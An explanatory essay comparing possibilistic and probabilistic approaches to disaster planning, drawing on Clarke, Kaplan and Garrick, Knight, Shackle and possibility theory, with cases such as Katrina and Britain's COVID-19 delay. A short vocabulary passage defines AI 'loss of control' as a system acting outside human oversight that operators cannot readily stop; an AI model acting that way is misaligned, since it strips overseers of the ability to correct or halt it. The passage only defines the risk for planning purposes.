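# Possibilistic versus probabilistic thinking in disaster planning and AI threat scenarios

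## Two ways of choosing which disasters to plan for

No government or company has the money or staff to prepare for every possible flood, epidemic, industrial accident, terrorist attack or other disaster, so planners have to choose. Many use probabilistic thinking. They estimate how likely each disaster is, usually combine that with how much harm it would do, and give the most attention to the disasters that rank highest. Others start with what could happen and how bad it would be, and treat likelihood as secondary. In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) calls this possibilistic thinking.

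The two approaches lead to the same decision in many cases, such as planning for a river that floods a town every few years. They differ on disasters that would be enormous but are very rare or have never happened, so their probability is either tiny or a guess. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities must choose between the same two approaches, since most of the catastrophes they worry about have no precedent.

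### The parts of a risk analysis

Risk analysts have a standard way of setting out what a planner needs to know. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each thing that can happen is a scenario, meaning a described course of events that leads to some outcome. The analyst writes down the scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and risk is then the whole set of these triplets:

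R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gave an example of one line in such a list: a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%, $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental trouble and embarrassment for the company. Since no list can include everything, Kaplan and Garrick added a last line for "other" scenarios that nobody has thought of, and analysts still argue about what probability to give it.

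Kaplan and Garrick use "hazard" for the set of scenarios, each paired with its damage, without the probabilities. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. A planner who ranks disasters only by how bad they could get is working from the list of hazards and ignoring the probabilities.

A planner who does use that column often boils each line down to one number. Expected harm is the harm of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

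expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Some textbooks define risk as this number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, for instance, notes that engineers often use the word this way, and that the result is in euros per year if damage is measured in euros and probability is per year. A single number is attractive because it lets a planner compare a flood with a fire.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked multiplying probability by damage because it makes a rare calamity look identical to a frequent nuisance. They preferred to keep the full curve, which shows for each level of damage the chance of suffering at least that much. Derbyshire (2026) makes a related complaint in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, pointing out that the expected number of deaths from a pandemic is an average over an imaginary endless run of pandemics, while a government has to live through the one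 that actually happens. Planners can still calculate expected harm, but both objections are reasons to be careful about letting it alone decide which disasters to plan for.

### When the probability is missing or in dispute

All of this assumes that the analyst has a probability to write down. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where the odds are measurable and "uncertainty" for cases where they are not. An insurer of ten thousand houses faces risk in Knight's sense, because it can estimate from past fires roughly how many will burn next year. Uncertainty arises mostly because a situation is so unusual that nobody can group it with similar cases and count them. A disaster that would be the first of its kind is a case of uncertainty.

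Knight qualified this. He thought that a person facing one isolated decision turns an opinion into something like odds anyway, and acts as if the odds were measurable. Kaplan and Garrick went much further. They treated probability as a degree of confidence and used frequency only to calibrate the scale. Someone who is as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 has a probability of 0.632 for it, even if the event can only happen once. On this view, a planner needs probability precisely when data are scarce. They also held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same assessment, which would mean that any lasting disagreement comes from different evidence or faulty reasoning.

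In practice, people do go on disagreeing. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), written for the RAND research institute, presents a method built around such cases. It defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, which makes the idea broader than Knight's. Two parties could agree on the odds of a dam failing and still be in deep uncertainty because one values the wetland below it far more than the other does.

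Anyone can assign a probability to an unprecedented event. These writers disagree about whether that number gives planners enough information to decide how to spend money.

Authors also differ in what they mean by "scenario" and "worst case." Kaplan and Garrick treat a scenario as a category, so "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. Lempert and colleagues use the word for one guess about how the world works combined with one choice of strategy, and they run up to millions of these combinations through a computer. A scenario is not necessarily a forecast in either sense.

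Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define a worst-case accident as the physically possible scenario with the highest consequence. To apply this definition, somebody has to decide what is physically possible, how far to follow the chain of effects and which kinds of harm to count. Clarke also makes the last point, saying that the "worst" depends on the benchmark one picks. Even Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was less bad than he had expected, because Lake Pontchartrain spilled into the city and the Mississippi did not. The worst case in any plan is therefore the most harmful outcome the analyst considered, and a different analyst may arrive at a different one.

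### A worked example

Suppose a planner has three scenarios on the list. The figures are invented, and the units of harm could be anything.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| B | 0.05 | 2,000 | 100 |
| C | between 0.000001 and 0.01 | 1,000,000 | between 1 and 10,000 |

Disaster A happens nearly every year and does modest damage. Disaster B is worse and happens about once in twenty years. Disaster C would be a catastrophe, and expert estimates of its probability range from one in a million to one in a hundred.

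A planner who ranks by expected harm puts A (100) above B (90). Where C ranks depends on its probability. It ranks first if the probability is above 0.0001, last if it is below 0.00009, and second in between. That middle range is tiny compared with the range in dispute, so in effect the experts are arguing about whether C is the most important item on the list or the least. A planner who ranks by worst case puts C first whatever its probability.

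Combining the two camps' estimates gives different results depending on the method. If a planner gives each camp equal weight and takes the ordinary average, the probability of C is about 0.005 and its expected harm is about 5,000, far more than B's. If the planner instead takes the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, the probability is 0.0001, and C ties with B. The ordinary average is the one that fits the arithmetic of expected harm, and it ranks C first even for a planner who is 99% sure that the one-in-a-million camp is right. Giving the other camp the remaining 1% makes C's expected harm about 101, slightly more than B's 100.

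Ranking by expected harm is therefore less effective than it seems at keeping extreme scenarios from dominating the list, because when the stakes are high enough, a small amount of belief in a frightening estimate can decide the ranking. Ranking by worst case has a different weakness. A new scenario D with a harm of 2,000,000 would go to the top, ahead of C, even if it were not remotely credible, so the planner would need a separate test for which scenarios to include.

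### Listing, effort and timing

A planner can decide separately which scenarios to list, how much effort to give each one, and when to act on one. People who argue about worst cases often treat these three decisions as one.

Adding a scenario to the list takes little work. Someone writes a page, perhaps holds an exercise, and notes what would have to be true for the scenario to happen. A planner can include anything that is possible and bad enough without committing money to it. Leaving a scenario off matters more than it seems, because nobody will then estimate its probability or cost.

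Money spent on one danger is not available for another, and a ranking by size of risk does not settle how to divide it. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that risk makes sense only alongside costs, benefits and the other options, and they suggested asking what else the same money would buy, such as road safety or clean drinking water. Suppose that, in the example, 60 units of money would either prevent nine-tenths of the harm from A or halve the probability of C. Spending it on A would save 81 units of expected harm a year. Spending it on C would save between 0.5 and 5,000 units, and would do more good than spending it on A only if the probability of C is above 0.000162. At a probability of 0.00012, C is the largest of the three risks, but the money still does more good on A. The largest risk can therefore be a poor use of the budget if nobody has a good way to reduce it.

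Planners also have to decide when to act. When COVID-19 reached the United Kingdom in early 2020, the government had to decide how long to wait for better figures. A planner who had already listed pandemics as a possible disaster and paid for preparations would have faced the same decision. The government modelled the spread first and brought in a strict quarantine about two weeks later than it could have. Derbyshire blames the habit of thinking in expected values, and he cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. But the early models also underestimated the rate of transmission, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from that habit and how much from bad inputs.

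A planner might use a different method for each decision, listing scenarios by possibility, dividing the budget by expected harm, and acting early on anything that looks irreversible. Much of the disagreement between possibilistic and probabilistic thinkers is easier to follow once it is clear which decision each is discussing.

### The AI vocabulary

In planning for AI dangers, *misuse* means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for example to help make a weapon. *Loss of control* means an AI system acting outside human oversight in a way its operators cannot readily stop or reverse. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. These evaluations mostly provide evidence about what can happen. If a model passes a test of weapons knowledge, it has shown an ability, but planners still have to estimate the chance that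 someone will use that ability to hurt people. A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

### The main positions

Clarke wants possibilistic thinking to balance probabilistic thinking, and he thinks it can be reasonable to consider the worst consequences even when they are improbable. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, replies that people who reason this way consider only half of the costs and benefits and end up treating the worst outcome as if it were certain. The sociologist Frank Furedi also criticizes the shift toward possibilistic thinking. Defenders of the precautionary principle, among them Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures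 against serious or irreversible damage. Derbyshire would keep the language of possibility but grade scenarios by how surprising they would be, without using probabilities. Lempert and colleagues would look for plans that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures, without trying to settle the probabilities first.

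## The sociological argument for planning around what could happen

Clarke, who taught at Rutgers University, finished *Worst Cases* a few months before Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. He argues that there are too few large disasters to give planners a usable probability distribution, that people who equate probability with reason lose sight of consequences, and that individuals and organizations already reason from consequences much of the time, whether or not they notice. He concludes that planners should add possibilistic thinking to their probabilistic thinking.

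Clarke has consistently presented possibilistic thinking as a way to add to probabilistic thinking rather than replace it. Clarke (2008), in *Possibilistic Thinking*, called it a complement and said that it does not ignore how likely an event is. In a January 2005 essay for the *Natural Hazards Observer*, Clarke wrote, "I do not advocate that we jettison probabilistic thinking." Critics of worst-case thinking still tend to describe it as a replacement. Schneier, for example, wrote that it substitutes speculation for risk analysis.

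Clarke's looser remarks invite that reading. He told Howard (2005), in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* interview *Disaster Could Have Been Far Worse, Says Sociologist*, that possibilities, not probabilities, matter to passengers in a failing plane. Howard writes in her introduction that he urges policy makers to look at worst cases "instead of" weighing the odds. Later in the interview he asked only for a balance. But he does not say how to strike one when the two approaches rank the same disasters differently, and a planner with a fixed budget needs to know that.

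### Too few disasters to draw a curve

Traffic planners can count thousands of car crashes a year, and last year's average tells them a lot about next year. Clarke says that extreme events have no such average. In an extract from his book that idiolect's *Probability/Possibility* (2005) quotes, he asks how anyone could talk about a normal distribution of extreme events. (A normal distribution is the bell curve, where most cases sit near the average and extreme ones become rare very quickly.)

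He is right about the bell curve, but statisticians also use other distributions. Disasters look more like a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few giant events make up a large part of the total. *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2* (Mamuji and Etkin, 2019) gives two examples. The costliest of the 100 most expensive weather disasters in the United States accounts for 16% of their combined cost, and the deadliest of the 100 worst explosions accounts for 17% of their combined deaths. If all hundred events were the same size, each would account for 1%.

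An analyst whose records omitted that one storm would therefore underestimate the total cost by 16%. This is a serious error, but the records would still be useful because the other 99 storms account for 84% of the cost. A storm worse than any on the list is a larger worry, because the analyst could not tell from the records how much it would add.

Both figures come from an earlier article, *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 1*, in which Etkin, Mamuji and Clarke (2018) say that analysts often leave out rare events. They admit that including these events is hard because both the methods and the data are weak. Their case study is an analysis of tanker spills off Canada's west coast that they consider biased. They also argue that planners who include worst cases are less likely to write "fantasy documents", Clarke's name for disaster plans that have little chance of working. This article shows most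 clearly how possibilistic thinking would complement probabilistic thinking in practice, with the analyst keeping the risk analysis and adding the rare events it left out.

The premise applies better to some disasters than to others. In *Radical uncertainty*, Kay (2016) distinguishes unlikely events in the tail of a known distribution from extreme events that nobody had imagined, and says that crises usually come from the second kind. No choice of probability distribution will help with an event that has no record, but forecasters have a long record of hurricanes.

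### How low odds make a danger look safe

Clarke's second premise, as he explained it to Howard, is that a probabilist who hears that the chance of something is really low sees little need to worry about it. Since almost any particular big disaster is unlikely in a given year, someone who thinks this way will consider nearly all of them safe to ignore. In the extract that idiolect quotes, Clarke adds that governments and institutions almost always have an interest in avoiding possibilistic thinking and offering reassuring probabilities instead.

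Clarke's historical example is the hurricane that hit Galveston, Texas, in 1900 and killed at least 8,000 people. According to Clarke, experts at the US Weather Bureau ignored a Cuban forecaster's warnings because they did not trust Cubans, and said that in all probability the storm would not turn sharply right. The storm did make that turn, but the Bureau had dismissed evidence that should have raised its estimate of the chance, so the example shows bad forecasting more than the harm of thinking in probabilities.

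The blog post that quotes Clarke's extract contains a better argument for him. Each rare disaster is unlikely, but the chance that at least one of them happens can be high. Suppose there are 1,000 independent kinds of disaster, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Clarke likes to quote the political scientist Scott Sagan's remark that things that have never happened before happen all the time. Ordinary probability theory predicts this. A planner who dismisses every disaster on a list because each is improbable has made a mistake in probability, since the chance that at least one of them will happen can still be high.

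So Clarke is attacking a threshold rule, under which planners ignore anything less likely than some cutoff. Clarke's second premise is strong against this rule but much weaker against ranking by expected harm, which has no such cutoff. The premise still matters in practice because officials do use thresholds.

### Flying and life insurance

Clarke supports his third premise, that people already reason from consequences, with examples from ordinary life. One is the fear of flying. Clarke grants that a car crash is more likely than a plane crash, but a plane crash is more likely to kill the people in it, and he concludes that fear of flying is not irrational. In symbols, the chance of dying on a trip is

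P(death) = P(crash) × P(death, given a crash)

Clarke draws attention to the second factor, which is also a probability. Someone deciding whether to drive or fly needs the product of the two factors. For someone already in a plane that is going down, the first factor is 1, so only the second matters. Clarke may have meant this in his remark to Howard.

Clarke's other example is life insurance. In the University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says that a person who buys a policy is betting on dying today. Dying today is unlikely, but nobody calls the purchase irrational, and people call those who go without a policy irresponsible.

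The analogy is weak because life insurance depends on some of the best probabilities anyone has. Insurers price policies from mortality tables, which give the share of people at each age who die within a year. Clarke is using an example of what Knight called measurable risk to defend planning for disasters that have no comparable tables.

The buyer also needs the probability to decide how much to pay for insurance. Suppose a family has $600,000, counting future earnings, and would have only $100,000 if the main earner died. The chance of that this year is 0.2%, so the expected loss is $1,000. If every halving of its money would hurt the family equally, it should be willing to pay up to about $2,150 for full cover. The family can sensibly pay twice the expected loss to avoid ruin, which supports Clarke. But if the chance of death were 0.02% and the stakes were the same, the most it should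 pay would fall to about $215.

Clarke told Howard that people who can afford life insurance buy it when they have children. A new baby barely changes a parent's odds of dying, but it makes the consequences of that death much worse, which prompts the purchase.

Life insurance also works because policyholders rarely die all at once, so premiums from the many who live cover the payouts for the few who die. But a flood hits a whole city on the same day. A payout is also meant to replace lost income, while disaster planning is meant to keep people alive.

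### What people foresaw before Katrina

Clarke's main case is New Orleans. Nine days after Hurricane Katrina made landfall, he wrote *Worst Case Katrina* (2005), an essay for the Social Science Research Council reviewing the warnings officials had received. HuffPost's *On the Horizon?* adds a warning he left out, a New Orleans scenario in the *Natural Hazards Observer*.

| Date | Who | Forecast or warning |
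|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Army Corps of Engineers and others | A simulated "Hurricane Pam" with 120 mph winds and up to 20 inches of rain, water over the levees and more than a million evacuees |
| November 2004 | *Natural Hazards Observer* | A New Orleans scenario, in a series on disasters waiting to happen |
| Early August 2005 | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Possibly one of the most active Atlantic hurricane seasons on record |
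| 27 August 2005 | National Hurricane Center | A hurricane watch for Louisiana |
| 28 August 2005 | Governor Kathleen Blanco, to President Bush | Damage beyond what state and local governments could handle |

After Katrina struck on 29 August, the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, said that the combination of events had "exceeded anybody's foresight". Clarke calls the flood "predictable and predicted" in the University of Chicago Press interview. He says that engineers knew how to prevent it, and that social scientists knew how many people would stay behind and what they would need.

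The people who built the city's flood defences had planned for something smaller. According to Clarke, they assumed a storm above Category 3, the middle of the five-step scale of hurricane strength, was very unlikely. Lieutenant General Carl Strock, who commanded the Army Corps of Engineers, said its projects had prepared the city for a probable scenario, not the worst case. Clarke quotes him as saying that the Corps had a 99.5% assurance that things would be fine, and that the other 0.5% had happened.

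This is an example of the threshold rule, and it supports Clarke's complaint about how officials use probability. But the same number can be used to argue for stronger levees. If Strock meant a 0.5% chance each year, the chance of at least one such flood is about 18% over 40 years and 39% over a century. Utne's *Flirting with Disaster* cites the geophysicist Bill McGuire's point that extreme events with a yearly chance far below 1% become nearly certain in the long run. Clarke mentions an early estimate of $150 billion for Katrina's cost. Half a percent of that is $750 million a year, before counting any deaths. A planner who ranked risks by expected harm would have put a lot of money into levees.

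Most of the warnings also came from probabilistic work. Forecasters use records of past storms to judge how active a season will be and where a hurricane will go. A well-forecast flood is a success for that kind of analysis, so Katrina is an odd example of its limits. In Kay's terms, it belongs in the tail of a known distribution.

In the Hurricane Pam exercise, officials had already considered what could happen, and their scenario was close to what did happen. Ron Castleman, a FEMA regional director, said that his teams had made great progress that week. The response still failed a year later. Clarke believes that officials had never really expected what they had simulated. He says a better outcome required somebody with the imagination to see the worst case, enough power to direct resources, and the decisiveness to act. By his account, more worst-case thinking would have met only one of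 these three conditions.

Clarke is candid about what acting on a possibility would have cost. He told Howard that a possibilistic thinker would have emptied New Orleans on the Thursday, four days before landfall. Then he asked what would have happened if the storm had turned around and gone to Tampa. If an evacuation costs *C* and would avoid harm *L* should the storm hit, the expected-harm rule is to evacuate when

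p > C / L

In a hypothetical case where evacuating a city costs $1 billion and would avoid $20 billion of harm if a hurricane hit, the evacuation is worth ordering once the chance of a hit passes 5%. Someone who looked only at what could happen would have to empty the city for every hurricane that might reach it. Clarke does not recommend that, and he counts NOAA's probabilities for storm paths, which the evacuation decision requires, among the good uses of probabilistic thinking.

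A review of his book in Christianity Today cites Hurricane Rita as evidence that worst-case thinking helps, since officials acted early for Rita and had not for Katrina. But Rita arrived less than a month after Katrina, so officials had just seen a city flood and did not have to imagine it.

### Telling a good "what if" from a bad one

Anyone can make up a catastrophe, so Clarke needs a way to limit which ones to consider. His 2008 article proposes several conceptual tools for disciplining possibilistic thinking. *Worst Cases* has a chapter on how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one. Clarke says in *Worst Case Disasters of the Past* that he does this in the chapter by using counterfactuals, which are questions about how events would have gone if something had been different.

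He applies them to the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, when two Boeing 747s hit each other and 583 people died. He says that perhaps a dozen things had to go wrong, and that preventing any one of them would have prevented the crash, which he calls the "small causes problem". It shows planners how many chances there were to prevent the disaster. It should also make them wary of long invented chains, because each added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. A chain of twelve independent steps, each with a 50% chance, has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening.

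The Baltimore tunnel fire is Clarke's best example of a forward-looking counterfactual. In July 2001 a freight train caught fire under the city. Clarke says even conservative estimates put the fire at 1,500°F for 24 hours, while federal rules require nuclear waste containers to withstand 1,475°F for 30 minutes. He asks what would have happened if the train had been carrying nuclear waste, and in his January 2005 essay he puts the result at 24 square miles of at least light contamination and $14 billion in cleanup costs.

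This is a good "what if" because the fire really happened, Clarke changes only the cargo, and the answer can be compared with a written standard. But a container required to survive for 30 minutes may last longer. Planners would need to test the container and find out how often such cargo goes through such tunnels.

Even a change of cargo is complicated to imagine, because before asking what would have followed from the change, someone has to choose how it came about. Noel Hendrickson calls this the problem of selecting antecedent scenarios. A train carrying nuclear waste might have taken another route, gone more slowly or left the flammable chemicals behind. Depending on the choice, the disaster is either plausible or nearly ruled out. Hendrickson argues in *Counterfactual reasoning and the problem of selecting antecedent scenarios* that the leading philosophical theories of counterfactuals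 do not solve this problem.

Clarke's scenarios for the future are less constrained. In one, an object from space explodes over Karachi with the force of a five-megaton bomb and kills five million people. Pakistani officers, already in a dispute with India over Kashmir, mistake it for a nuclear attack, and millions more die in the war that follows. Every step is possible, but Clarke has chosen the place and time that make the outcome worst.

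One real event makes the last step easier to believe. A notice of the book in the London Review of Books retells Clarke's story of a sentry at a Minnesota air base who shot at an intruder, which turned out to be a bear, during the Cuban Missile Crisis and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, the one for nuclear war, and pilots had almost readied their nuclear-armed planes when somebody noticed the mistake. Near misses like this give planners more than imagination to work from, because they show that at least part of the chain has already happened.

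The same notice is sceptical about the rest. It quotes Clarke's advice to think of nursing homes as "excellent terrorist targets" and raises the question of which other priorities a government should shelve to prepare for the worst. Counterfactuals cannot answer this, because dividing a budget also requires some idea of how likely each scenario is, or at least a grading of how possible it is.

Imagination has its own bias, which Clarke describes. In July 1998 a tsunami killed more than 2,200 people in Papua New Guinea, and the *New York Times* ran six stories about it the following week, one on the front page. Clarke says people are more likely to call a disaster the worst when its victims resemble them. Planners who list worst cases presumably do the same, and may leave out disasters that would mostly kill people they seldom think about.

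### Accidents that nobody lists

Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, gave a reason why even a careful list will have gaps. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex, but its mistakes spread slowly enough for people to fix them. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

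His leading example was Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup supply was blocked because workers had left its valves closed after maintenance. Then a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that it had shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling water.

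None of these faults was remarkable alone. But a plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts that could fail together, and more than 41 billion groups of four. Most of those combinations are harmless, and no analyst can check them all to find the dangerous ones.

This is a problem for anyone who adds up the probabilities of the accidents on a list, because the total omits accidents that aren't on it. Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for "other" scenarios is meant to cover those, but someone still has to guess its probability. It is also a problem for worst-case thinkers, who are no better at imagining a particular combination of four faults.

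Planners can instead start from the outcome. They can suppose that a reactor core has melted, for whatever reason, and ask whether the building would hold the radiation in and whether the neighbours could get away. Possibilistic thinking has a real advantage here because these questions don't require knowing the cause, but it is less help to someone trying to prevent the meltdown.

Perrow went further and argued that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because their accidents could be catastrophic and no reform would rule them out. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley doubted that such accidents are so hard to avoid. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found organizations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. Perrow can reply that a rare accident is still inevitable eventually, but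 his theory is little help in estimating how soon, which a government choosing between nuclear power and coal would want to know.

### Disorganizing for disaster

Clarke's practical advice also works without a list of causes. He wants people to "disorganize for disaster" by moving money, equipment and training out of large central agencies and down to the places where people live and work. In the University of Chicago Press interview, he says individuals should assume organizations will fail them. The first responder after a plane crash is the passenger in the next seat, and in an office fire it is whoever sits in the next cubicle. Schools, workplaces and religious congregations would need supplies and some idea of what to do.

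He would also expand governments' lists of critical infrastructure, which mostly cover power grids, energy and telecommunications. In a severe flu epidemic, undertakers become critical because somebody has to deal with the bodies. If toxic gas drifts toward a city, most people are safest indoors, and a first-grade teacher becomes responsible for keeping a roomful of children safe.

Much of this preparation appeals to planners because it is useful in many disasters. A school that has stored water and practised keeping children inside is better off in a chemical leak, a storm or an accident that nobody thought of. Planners can therefore compare the modest cost of preparing with the chance that some disaster will happen, which is much easier to estimate than the chance of a particular one.

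Clarke's plan depends on ordinary people behaving sensibly, and he says five decades of disaster research have found panic to be very rare. Officials who expect panic hoard information and resources, which leaves everyone else less prepared. His Katrina essay fits that research less well, because it describes gunfights and a breakdown of social order that he doubts any disaster researcher would have predicted. He wrote it on 7 September, before anyone had a full count of the dead, and he blamed the disorder on official failure.

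New Orleans also shows the limits of local preparation. Most of the people who stayed behind were poor, and many had no car. Neighbours could have checked on them and shared food, but they could not have supplied the buses and trains to evacuate them, or rebuilt the levees. Some of the danger came from decisions made long before the storm. Freudenburg, Gramling and colleagues use New Orleans as one of two cases of how social factors help create "natural" disasters, and a neighbourhood has little control over those factors. Clarke accepts that large organizations have to take part, because the tasks are too big for anyone else. In his account of Katrina, the US military was ready to drop food, but FEMA did not ask it to.

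## How possibility can be defined and graded without probabilities

Clarke uses "possibilistic" informally, and his tests for a good "what if" mostly help a planner decide whether to include a scenario. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have developed formal versions of the idea, in which possibility comes in degrees and there are rules for combining them. A planner could use these degrees to separate a credible scenario from a far-fetched one without assigning a probability to either.

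### Potential surprise

From the 1940s onward, the English economist G. L. S. Shackle developed one of the earliest ways to grade possibility without probabilities. He was interested in decisions that a person makes only once, such as whether to start a particular business. For each outcome, the person rates how surprised they would be if it happened, assuming they still saw the world as they do today. Shackle called this rating potential surprise. On a scale from 0 to 10, 0 means the person sees little or nothing to prevent the outcome, and 10 means they think it is impossible.

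Potential surprise measures disbelief, and people can disbelieve several things at once or none of them. If any of three candidates could win an election without surprising anyone, all three have a potential surprise of 0, while their probabilities would have to add up to 1. Shackle required only that at least one outcome on a complete list get a 0, since something has to happen. The surprise of "A or B" is the smaller of the surprise of A and the surprise of B. The surprise of "A and B" is the larger of the surprise of A and the surprise of B once A has happened.

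The rule for "A and B" does not penalize a story for being long. If none of twelve steps would surprise anyone, the whole chain gets a grade of 0, however improbable the steps are together. The grade for Clarke's imagined war after an explosion over Karachi would therefore not reflect how many steps the story needs.

Shackle's planner judges each option by its most striking gain and most striking loss, considering both how large and how surprising they are. In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur is considering a $5,000 investment. The most striking loss is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and the most striking gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. The entrepreneur then compares this pair with the pairs for other investments. Shackle's theory allows different people to find different outcomes striking.

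### The rules of possibility theory

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh developed graded possibility for a different reason in the late 1970s. According to Didier Dubois, Zadeh mainly wanted to represent the vague words in which people express what they know. If a witness says that a flood was "deep", two metres fits the word completely and half a metre fits it only partly. Dubois and Henri Prade developed the idea into what is now possibility theory. In that theory, Shackle's surprise is a degree of impossibility, so a surprise of 3 out of 10 becomes a possibility of 0.7.

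The philosopher Joel Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, sets out the rules. An analyst gives each outcome a possibility between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible), and at least one outcome must get a 1. A group of outcomes is as possible as its most possible member, so

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

The theory also has a measure of necessity, which is high when every alternative to A is hard to believe:

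N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Suppose an engineer lists what might follow the next serious fault at a power station. The station might shut down without affecting anyone else (a contained failure), or the fault might black out the region (a regional failure). A third category, the residual, covers everything the engineer has not listed. The engineer gives a contained failure a possibility of 1, a regional failure 0.7 and the residual 0.4.

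The possibility that the failure will not be contained, meaning that it will be regional or unlisted, is the larger of 0.7 and 0.4, which is 0.7. The necessity of a contained failure is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The engineer thinks a contained failure is fully possible but is only slightly committed to expecting one. The necessity of a regional failure is 0, because a contained failure is fully possible.

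An engineer who knew nothing would give every outcome a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. Probability has no equally simple way to express ignorance. Analysts usually give each outcome the same probability instead, but the result then depends on how they divide up the outcomes. If the two outcomes are a contained failure and a regional failure, the regional failure gets a probability of 1/2. If the engineer splits contained failures into short and long ones, the probability of a regional failure drops to 1/3, though nobody has learned anything about the power station. Katzav points to the same problem in estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide rises.

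### A new scenario and the residual

Suppose a colleague thinks of a scenario the engineer missed, in which the fault spreads to a neighbouring country. The engineer takes this scenario out of the residual and gives it a possibility of 0.4. The other values stay the same.

An analyst using probabilities might have started with 0.75 for a contained failure, 0.20 for a regional failure and 0.05 for the residual. If the analyst gives the new scenario a probability of 0.10, it is too large to come out of the residual. Keeping 0.05 for whatever is still unlisted leaves 0.85 for the two original scenarios, so their combined probability has to fall from 0.95.

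| Outcome | Possibility before | Possibility after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained failure | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Regional failure | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Spread to a neighbouring country | not listed | 0.4 | not listed | 0.10 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Derbyshire argues that this makes potential surprise a solution to the residual problem, which Kaplan and Garrick left open when they added a line for "other" scenarios. People tend to underestimate the probability of that line. Someone estimating the chance of being late tomorrow may give a lower figure than the sum of their estimates for oversleeping, traffic and meeting a friend on the way. When new scenarios turn up, the analyst has to lower the probabilities of the old ones, and Derbyshire worries that policymakers will give less attention to a catastrophe whose probability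 has just gone down.

He also uses an example from Feduzi and Runde, in which a woman believes an urn contains only red and black balls, then draws a yellow one. If she gave yellow a probability of 0, no amount of updating can raise it, and she has to start again with a new list of colours. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, normally guard against this by giving everything logically possible a probability above 0. She could have kept 5% for "some other colour", but she would still have to decide how to divide that 5% among colours she had not thought of.

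The problem is smaller than Derbyshire suggests. In the table, the probability of a regional failure falls only from 0.20 to 0.18, and a contained failure is still 3.75 times as likely. Probabilities also have to add up to 1 only when the outcomes exclude each other. A flood and an epidemic can happen in the same year, so adding epidemics to a list of disasters does not require lowering the probability of a flood. Derbyshire accepts that an analyst can give a single event a probability without adjusting the probabilities of others. His remaining objection is that probability keeps attention on what people already know.

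Potential surprise also requires a grade for the residual. If the engineer had given the new scenario a possibility of 0.8, the necessity of a contained failure would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, and the residual's earlier grade of 0.4 would clearly have been too low. A cautious engineer could give the residual a 1 from the start, but then every outcome on the list would have a necessity of 0, and the analysis would give no reason to expect any of them.

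### The British delay in March 2020

Derbyshire's main example is the British government's decision to model the spread of COVID-19 before ordering a strict quarantine. Shackle called such decisions "crucial experiments" because making them changes the circumstances so much that nobody can make the same decision again. Infections were growing exponentially, so waiting removed the possibility of containing the outbreak with little harm. Derbyshire thinks that if officials had used potential surprise, they would have looked at the best and worst outcomes of each option and might have ordered the quarantine immediately.

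From the estimate that one week of delay led to 23,000 deaths, he reasons that, because of exponential growth, two weeks may have led to "many more than 50,000". Exponential growth implies a smaller number. If each week of delay multiplies the eventual deaths by the same factor, the last week adds more deaths than the week before it. If the last week added 23,000, the two weeks together would have added fewer than 46,000, or about 34,500 if deaths doubled with each week of delay.

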